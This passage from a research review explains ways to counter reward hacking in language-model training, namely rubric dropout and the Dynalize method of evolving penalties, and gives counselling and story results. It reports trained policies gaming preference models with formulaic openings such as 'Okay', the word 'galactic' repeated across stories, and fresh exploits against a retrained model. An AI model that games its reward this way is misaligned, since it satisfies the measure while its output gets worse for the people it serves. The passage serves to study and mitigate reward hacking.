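Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. From its peak to step 600, the science score fell by 21.5 points with the full list of criteria and by 16.4 points with half of them removed. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a policy scoring 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to someone who cannot run the stronger judge often enough to find the peak.

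Removing 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse medical results than removing none. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method, because one can still reward a trick after the other is removed. Grouping similar criteria and removing them together improved the results further.

Dropout can weaken a consistency reward by removing the rubric item that covers contradictions. In the four-item chat rubric from the previous section, not contradicting the persona is worth 4 points out of 10. Keeping at least three items means removing at most one, so the contradiction item would be missing in up to a quarter of cases. In those cases, the policy could contradict its persona without losing points. A designer might do better to keep that item every time and apply dropout only to the others.

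### Writing new penalties during training

Rubric dropout varies criteria written in advance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes a method, Dynalize, that generates new ones while the policy trains. Researchers at Sword Health and several other institutions tested it on mental health counselling and short stories.

In the counselling task, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model writes the counsellor's next reply to a patient. The preference model learned from the judgements of clinical psychologists. Training ran for 200 steps, with 16 replies to each of 32 prompts per step, as follows:

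1. Every five steps, a second language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the 512 replies from the previous step. It sees their preference scores and whether each scored above or below the average for its prompt.
2. It looks for bad habits among the higher-scoring replies, since training already discourages the others. It describes each habit in a sentence or two that a judge could apply to a single reply.
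3. A program drops any habit that lacks evidence from at least two prompts, and another language-model check drops those that an active penalty already covers. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller and faster judge, also a Qwen model, checks every new reply against all the active penalties.
5. A penalty leaves the list once the policy no longer triggers it.

The reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$ at step $t$ is

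$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{PM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the preference model's score, $B_t$ is the current list of penalties, and $h_j$ is 1 if the judge finds habit $j$ in the reply and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5, so a habit that added more than that to the preference score would still have paid.

The researchers measured quality independently of the reward using MindEval, in which the policy counsels 50 simulated patients and a judge rates the conversations from 1 to 6. For stories, they used a creative-writing benchmark scored out of 100. "Late average" in the table covers steps 150 to 200.

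| Task | Reward | Best outside score | Late average | Preference score, late average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counselling | Preference model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Preference model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without the penalties, the preference score kept rising while the outside score fell, and the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. With the penalties, that share grew in the same way at first, until a penalty covering such openings was added.

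Replies also became longer and more crowded. One patient, asked about a moment of irritation, answered only that it "kinda took over". The policy trained without penalties recapped the patient's week and offered a choice of three exercises. The policy trained with penalties asked what had happened in that moment, although it still opened with "Got it" and asked two questions.

In the story task, the unpenalised policy used the word "galactic" in almost every story at the end of training, whatever the prompt. Such habits also appeared in the model's private reasoning, which the preference model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

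Some of the new penalties GLM 5.2 wrote dealt with repetition and inconsistency, though nobody had asked it to address either. In the story task, it penalised using a line of the prompt as a refrain, repeating the same confrontation with new villains, and changing a character's name partway through. In counselling, it penalised replies that spent three or more sentences restating the patient's words.

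### How much of the gain is real

If a designer had stopped the unpenalised counselling run at its best saved version, the late advantage of the penalties would have been 0.15 instead of 0.45. For stories, the same comparison reduces the advantage from 4.8 points to 1.9. The comparison slightly favours early stopping, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Unlike rubric dropout, the penalties still seem to improve on early stopping, but only by part of the headline gain.

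About half of the 0.45 gain comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrases. Late in training, the unpenalised policy scored 2.52 on it and the penalised policy 3.66. The penalties targeted such phrases, so a large gain there is unsurprising. The average on the other four criteria was 3.60 without the penalties and 3.89 with them.

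GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations, so its judgments could have been biased towards replies that matched its own preferences. The researchers therefore had two other models rate the same counselling conversations.

| Judge | Preference model only: best | Preference model only: late average | With penalties: late average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
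| Kimi-K3 | 3.85 | 3.59 | 4.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.90 | 3.40 | 4.04 |

All three judges' scores for the unpenalised policy declined during training, and all three scored the final penalised policy above even the best version of the unpenalised one. A quirk of GLM 5.2's judging is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the judges could share the same preferences, GLM 5.2 still played every patient, and no other judges checked the story scores. No psychologists or patients rated the finished policies, and the main comparison uses only one training run with the penalty and one without.

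### Longer conversations and a retrained preference model

The researchers tested whether the preference model would favour "Okay" less once it could see that the previous three replies also began with it. They let the counselling policy write up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient and averaged the replies' preference scores. The outside score again rose and then fell while the preference score kept climbing. With the penalties, the outside score stayed high. Several of the habits were the same as before, such as asking several questions at once.

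This version penalized the policy once per conversation for each distinct habit, so showing a habit in all four replies drew the same penalty as showing it in one.

The other obvious remedy is to train the preference model against the exploits. The researchers built about 15,000 new pairs from the training rollouts. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored highly with the original preference model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a new preference model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so.

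The new model's accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a policy trained on it alone gamed it too. The outside score rose and fell as before. When the researchers ran Dynalize with the new model, most of the habits it listed were new, including praise for the patient's insight as "really useful" and curt sign-offs such as "Night." But penalties for stacked questions and for restating the patient's words appeared again.

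The formula of Aouad and colleagues gives some reason to expect a small effect, because going from 30,000 comparisons to 45,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 2%. The new pairs could have helped more than that because, unlike ordinary comparisons, they targeted known faults. But they could cover only habits that the first policy had already learned.

### What evolving penalties miss

Dynalize has a similar weakness, because it can penalise a habit only after the policy has begun to show it, and only if the habit appears under at least two prompts in the sample of 32 replies. If a habit is spread evenly across prompts, the chance of meeting this second condition in any one reading is 4% when the habit appears in 1% of replies, 47% at 5%, and 99% at 20%. The method is therefore good at stopping habits from becoming widespread but will usually miss those that stay rare, so a contradiction that occurs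 in one reply in a hundred could persist throughout training.

The judge also evaluates each reply using only that reply and its conversation, and the instructions to GLM 5.2 require penalties that work under this limit. But the researchers point out that one "Okay" is harmless and that the harm comes from most replies starting with it. Penalising every "Okay" also removes the harmless uses, and the policy can still settle on "Got it" instead. Comparing how often an opening appears across the whole batch with how often people use it would measure the harm more directly. The version of unlikelihood training that penalised overused words made the same kind of comparison.

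GLM 5.2 can also misjudge what counts as a fault. For instance, a judge that applied the penalty for long restatements too freely would discourage ordinary supportive listening. The check for duplicates also let some overlapping penalties through. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern explaining why a symptom matters or why an exercise works, so a reply with one such explanation could lose 0.5 for each of those penalties active at the time.

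A judge must check each reply against every active penalty, which makes training more expensive. The list of penalties also tends to grow, because common habits never quite disappear. The researchers tested the method only on policies trained for a single task, where one habit can spread to nearly every reply and is easy to find. A general assistant might develop different habits for different kinds of request, and 32 replies would then reveal less about each.

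Other researchers will find the counselling results hard to check because the conversations and the preference model are private. The story task would be easier to test independently because it used public prompts and a public preference model.
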